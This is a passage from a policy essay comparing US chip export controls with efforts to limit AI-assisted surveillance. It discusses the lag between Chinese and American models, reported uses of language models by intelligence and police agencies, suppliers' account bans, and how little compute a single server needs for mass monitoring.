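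The formula assumes that the developer learns about each improvement as soon as its rivals do, which shortens the delay, and that it gets no more chips in the meantime, which lengthens it. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research itself, because researchers need it to try out ideas. A country with fewer chips may therefore discover fewer improvements, which would lower its *g*.

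Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that the gap had ranged from four to fourteen months. At the end of 2026, the strongest models with public weights are Chinese, and they are still some months behind the best American models. If their developers keep publishing, a foreign government that loses access to an American model can expect to download something comparable within about a year. That pushes both *r* and *q* towards 1 in the formula for enforcement and replacement.

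Chinese developers might stop publishing their models, since Beijing could decide that the best ones are too valuable to give away. The average lag also hides differences between tasks. Test scores can make a model look closer to the frontier than it is on long, messy work, but on the narrow task that led to the June order, a Chinese model was not behind at all. A seven-month lag gives enough time to repair a lot of software against cyberattacks, but it matters much less to a police force that wants to read its citizens' messages for twenty years.

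### Language models in police and intelligence work

Language models can help an agency search data it has already collected. In March 2025, the Guardian and the magazines +972 and Local Call reported that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was training a model on a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian conversations. Officers would be able to ask it questions about the people they monitored. The reporters could not establish whether the unit had begun to use it.

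Most of the other public evidence comes from suppliers reviewing their own records. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT for help with code and sales material for a tool that monitored social media for Chinese political topics, including calls for protests in Western countries. The users said the tool's reports went to Chinese security services, but OpenAI could not confirm this. In October, it described another user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who wanted help with a proposal to track Uyghurs' travel by comparing transport bookings with police records. The requests show what people wanted to build, which is weaker evidence than a working system.

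OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid various kinds of surveillance in their terms of use, and a customer that breaks those terms can lose its account. But the social media tool appeared to run at least partly on Llama, a model whose weights Meta had published. OpenAI could refuse to help the tool's developers debug it, but had no way to shut it down. Meta also has terms of use, but it cannot see who runs a downloaded copy.

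Microsoft had more leverage. In September 2025 it disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. No export control required Microsoft to do this. The Guardian's sources said the unit had already moved the data out and planned to use Amazon instead, so it may have lost little besides time.

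A supplier that bans certain uses of its products can also come into conflict with its own government. Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Department of War designated the company a supply chain risk. Some people saw the June order as a continuation of that dispute, according to Just Security, though the Amazon report is enough to explain it. Either way, a company has reason to hesitate over such a ban if the department that buys its products objects.

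### Delaying a rival and changing a government's conduct

Chip controls and surveillance controls have different aims, which may make comparing them misleading. The stated aim of the January rule's conditions is to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. At the December hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott described a race to control machine intelligence that somebody would win (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). IFP's *Emerging Technology* describes the strategy as denying powerful computing to strategic rivals.

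Controls meant to slow a rival can succeed just by delaying it. If Chinese developers stay seven months behind for ten years, the policy has achieved its aim, even though they eventually get every capability they were denied. Pakistan replaced its firewall supplier within a year at most, and people who wanted to protect Pakistani internet users reasonably count that as a failure. An official trying to slow a rival might be pleased with a year's delay. So the poor results of surveillance controls do not show that chip controls will fail, and export controls might still not protect dissidents even if chip controls succeed.

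Monitoring a population also takes far fewer chips than competing at the frontier, which requires at least tens of thousands, and more every year. A police force with one server of eight H100s, running at the same 40 per cent efficiency, could have a 70-billion-parameter model read a million 100-word posts in roughly two hours. Models of that size are available with public weights. No plausible level of enforcement will keep a single server out of a country, and the 760-chip threshold in the November rule would not apply to it.

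The comparison is more apt for evasion, and officials who enforce one set of controls could learn a good deal from the other. But they would need different evidence to judge the results of each. BIS can assess a chip control by estimating how much computing a rival has and how capable its models are, without knowing how the rival treats its citizens. None of the new conditions in the January rule concerns repression, though exporters must still confirm that the buyer is not on a blacklist. An H200 export could therefore meet all the new conditions and still benefit a Chinese police contractor that is not blacklisted.
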